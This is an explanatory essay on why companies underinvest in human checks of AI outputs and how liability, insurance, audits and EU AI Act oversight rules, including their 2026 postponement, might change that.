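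### A check that is worthwhile for everyone except the company

Suppose 1% of an AI's outputs are wrong and each error causes a loss of $1,000. Checking an output costs $5 and always catches an error, so each check is worth doing because it prevents an average of $10 of harm. But the company that uses the AI bears only $100 of each loss, and other people bear the rest. Each check therefore saves the company an average of $1, less than the $5 it costs, so the company skips it.

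Economists call the other people's share of the loss an externality. A well-informed, rational company can still skip the check. If it checks anyway, it spends $4 more per output than a rival that doesn't, which is hard to keep up if both sell the same service.

The externality also makes companies stop checking too early as AI improves. If the error rate fell gradually, the company would drop the check at 5%, when it was no longer worth the cost to the company, even though it would be worth the cost overall until the rate reached 0.5%. In the economic model of Catalini and colleagues, such a company budgets too little for verification.

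### Making the company pay for the loss

Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A company that bears the whole $1,000 loss saves $10 with a $5 check, so it pays for the check. But if it expects to pay less than half of the loss, as is often the case, it will still skip the check.

| What the company expects | Average saving from the $5 check | Does it check? |
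|---|---|---|
| It bears $100 of each loss | $1 | No |
| It pays for every loss in full | $10 | Yes |
| It has a 60% chance of closing before the harm appears | $4 | No |
| Victims can prove only 40% of errors | $4 | No |
| It can pay at most $400 per loss | $4 | No |

Some harm appears late. By the time a ten-year investment plan fails, for example, the company may have closed. Other harm is hard to trace. If an AI wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may never learn that an AI was involved, let alone prove that it made a mistake.

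The limit on what a company can pay matters most for rare disasters. Suppose software makes an error once in a million payments, and the error costs $100 million. A $5 check of each payment would prevent an average of $100 of harm, twenty times its cost. But a company worth $4 million can't lose more than that, so the check saves it an average of only $4, and the company skips it.

Higher damages could make up for errors that victims can't prove. If they can prove 40% of errors, paying $2,500 for each proven one would bring the company's average saving back to $10. But Bauer points out that contract law can stop companies from promising such payments. English and American courts may refuse to enforce agreed damages that are out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest. Using approximate figures, Bauer examined ten combinations of profession and common-law jurisdiction and found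 that only British software development and British auditing allowed a large enough promise. Elsewhere, a company might do better to keep detailed logs so that clients can prove more errors.

Insurance can also give the company a reason to check, but only if the premium depends on whether it does. An insurer that covers the full loss and knows whether the company checks would charge about $10 per output without the check and almost nothing with it, so the check is worth buying. An insurer that can't tell would charge the same either way. The check would then save the company nothing, so insurance would remove the incentive that liability created.

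Even perfect liability doesn't guarantee that a person will do the checking. A liable company will buy the cheapest check that works, which may be another AI, as with the automated approval that is now the default in Claude Code. The company will also stop checking once the error rate falls below 0.5%. Stopping does little harm if the company knows the error rate and compensates anyone harmed by the remaining errors.

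### What does European law require?

Lawmakers can also require human oversight directly. The EU's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, border control and the courts. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

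- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses certain serious risks.

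These duties cover most of what a reviewer needs, but they are vague about time. Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or limits how many cases one person may review, though an employer that allows ten seconds per case might struggle to show that it provides the necessary support.

That makes compliance hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but testing whether the overseer would press it at the right moment requires something like the planted errors that some employers could use to test reviewers.

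### What changed in July 2026?

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and in force since 27 July, postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. Duties for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

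According to the regulation, the rules were delayed because neither the technical standards that companies need nor the national authorities that would enforce the rules were ready on time. But if the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about twentyfold during the sixteen-month delay.

Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a company puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The company may keep selling new units of the same model. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major changes afterwards, although AI products change so often that many may lose the exemption quickly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

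Two other changes affect reviewers. The European Commission may relax some duties, including human oversight, for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection. And employers must now take measures to support staff in learning about AI, rather than ensure that they know enough about it. The regulation explicitly doesn't require employers to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

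The amended Act also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. If these define effective oversight in terms an inspector can measure, the delay may produce better rules than the original timetable would have. But if they only repeat the articles, the delay will have given companies more time without helping reviewers.

### Do these rules make oversight any better?

Oversight rules may do harm if people can't do what the rules require. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed that officials must use their own discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

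Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one without reading it. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. American judges, for example, frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so detained more people. None of the policies defined meaningful involvement, and automation bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to check the machine.

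Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make bad tools acceptable. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators and said that facial recognition hadn't failed, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have noticed the mistake, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen the tool, and having a human reviewer let them blame someone else for its errors.

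The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a related problem in *State v. Loomis*. It allowed judges to consult a program's score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence, and it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and then it needs to be good enough to justify those changes.

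Most of Green's evidence concerns older tools that produce scores or matches, and some of it is more encouraging. Staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania, for instance, overrode many of its errors. But later studies of chatbots and coding agents have found similar weaknesses in reviewers, so Green's first criticism has held up well.

Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. The proposal wouldn't abolish human oversight or ban government algorithms, but it would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants the tool. Frontline workers would no longer have to make up for tools that should never have been bought.

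### Can review be thorough and still save time?

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of British policing, that general-purpose AI makes the problem worse. They contrast it with narrow AI, which does one defined task. A narrow tool might give a suspect a risk score with a known error rate. The officer then adds facts the tool lacks and decides what to do, without recalculating the score.

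A chatbot that summarises a case file does analysis that an officer would otherwise do. To find a mistake in the summary, the officer must already know the file or read it. Relins and Birks conclude that police forces can't have both the promised time savings and meaningful review, because review takes the time and expertise that the AI was supposed to free up.

That is too strong as a general rule. In the *GDPval* test, experts took about a quarter as long to review the work as to do it themselves. An officer can also check a quotation against the page it came from without reading the whole file. But to find a witness the summary leaves out, the officer has to read the file itself. The conflict is therefore sharpest where omissions matter most, as they often do in police work.

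Relins and Birks also doubt that police forces can reserve careful review for high-stakes uses. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is in danger. Rules that require review only for listed uses can miss such a summary, because the person who approved it didn't know how it would be used.

They recommend a pause in operational use until researchers develop ways to test these systems on specific police tasks. An independent body would decide when the evidence was good enough, and could suspend a system if its model changed. They also want forces to prefer narrow tools where these would do the job. The drawback of a pause is that officers would keep spending hours on paperwork that AI could shorten. The argument for it is that forces find it hard to withdraw a tool once they have paid for it, promised savings from it and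 come to depend on it.

### What can a mandate achieve?

The best argument for oversight rules is that they can make organisations pay for review they would otherwise skip. The company in the first example gains $4 on each output by skipping the check. If inspectors examine one output in 1,000, a fine of more than $4,000 for each missing check they find removes that gain. Rules can also require training, enough staff, and tests of whether reviewers catch errors, even when no victim could prove a loss.

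The spending helps only if inspectors check whether reviewers catch errors. Asking for results on planted errors forces the company to pay for something closer to the $5 check. If inspectors ask only for proof that someone clicked "approve", the company can comply with a two-second click that costs about 3 cents. Green's criticism is therefore strongest against rules that only require a person to be present.

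Rules can also ensure that someone is held responsible for a mistake. Green worries that this will be the least powerful person involved, but Article 26 puts its duties on the organisation that uses the AI. If that organisation gives a reviewer no training or authority, it has broken the law. How much this helps will depend on whether regulators pursue such cases or only punish the employee who approved the AI's output.

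### Can a company prove that its people still have the skill?

Clients might pay for human review voluntarily if they could tell which companies do it well, but they increasingly can't judge this from the work. Bauer cites a study of an online labour market by Galdin and Silbert (2025), which found that after language models became available, written applications lost almost all their power to predict whether a worker would complete the job.

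A company could promise to pay for errors to show that its staff are still skilled at catching them. Suppose its AI is wrong on 10% of jobs, clients can prove half of the errors that staff miss, and the company promises $1,000 for each proven error. A company whose staff catch 80% of errors expects to pay $10 per job, while one whose staff catch only 20% expects to pay $40. If clients pay an extra $25 for jobs with this promise, the skilled company gains by offering it and the unskilled one loses. Clients can therefore use the promise to identify skilled companies, which they can't do from the work alone.

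In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) examines what happens when an insurer backs the promise. Suppose both companies insure 90% of it with an insurer that can't tell them apart and charges each $22.50 per job, its average expected payout. The skilled company's total cost rises to $23.50, while the unskilled one's falls to $26.50.

| | Skilled company's cost per job | Unskilled company's cost per job |
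|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 | $40 |
| Insurer can't tell them apart | $23.50 | $26.50 |
| Insurer audits both fully | $10 | $40 |

Without insurance, any extra price between $10 and $40 separates the two companies. With an insurer that doesn't audit, the extra price must fall within a $3 range to do so. An insurer that audits staff rosters, training records and emergency drills can charge each company for its own risk, which restores the difference between them. Bauer proves more generally that an insurer's capital makes such promises more informative only to the extent that the insurer audits.

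Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, which might benefit from such audits, and both papers present models rather than trials. In 2025 and 2026 insurers began to offer AI liability cover with limits in the tens of millions, but from January 2026 some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI. Promises of this kind also give clients no information about a company's skill when the company isn't the one that pays. In German child protection, for example, the state takes on the liability.

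### Outside auditors for AI developers

The US government has asked the largest developers to accept outside scrutiny. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

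Auditors could make it harder for a company to claim safeguards it doesn't have. But they oversee the companies' systems and can't approve each of the billions of outputs the models produce. The companies also hire the auditors, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the agreement behind the deadlines is nonbinding. A company that misses a deadline may be embarrassed, but it faces no fine under the agreement.

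### Two pilots and trading halts

Some costly human checks have survived for decades because a rule requires them. Large passenger aircraft must carry at least two pilots, even though the autopilot does most of the flying on a typical trip. The pilots check each other's work. Airlines would save money by using only one pilot, but if the second costs $300 an hour and the aircraft carries 150 passengers, each passenger pays only $2 an hour for the extra safety.

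The number of pilots an airline needs also grows only as fast as its number of flights, and each extra flight needs an expensive aircraft. An extra AI output costs almost nothing, so if a rule required two people to check each one, there would soon be too few people to do it. Even in aviation, regulators accepted smaller crews after automatic systems took over the work of the flight engineer that airliners used to carry.

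The AI Act also has a two-person rule. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 forbids acting on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The rule may therefore not apply where people need it most, since a false match in those areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

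Stock markets replaced human judgement with an automatic limit. Computers trade too fast for anyone to approve each order, so American exchanges normally stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. The pause gives people time to think, and it works because exchanges can see prices fall within seconds. They could not set a similar limit for investment advice that takes ten years to prove bad.

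### Can rules keep the verification window open?

Liability and mandates can keep a company paying for checks that are worth their cost but that it would rather skip, but they can't make a check worthwhile once reviewers have stopped catching most errors. If the reviewer in the first example caught 14% of errors instead of all of them, the $5 check would prevent only $1.40 of harm, and a law requiring it would mostly waste money.

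Checks can also become too expensive. If harder work raised the price of a check from $5 to $12, even a fully liable company would skip it and pay an average of $10 in damages. A regulator could still require the check, at a net cost of $2 per output. That might be right where money can't repair the harm, such as when an innocent person goes to prison, but it would be hard to justify for invoices.

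The remaining option is to limit the use of AI to what people can properly check. Relins and Birks propose a version of this for the police, and the two-pilot rule has a similar effect on airlines. Such limits can last where the number of decisions grows slowly, each decision matters a great deal, and a regulator can refuse permission, as in sentencing, surgery and air travel. In most software and office work, anyone can produce more at almost no cost and much of the harm is hard to trace, so rules are more likely to slow the loss of human review than to prevent it, unless cheaper ways of checking are developed in the meantime.
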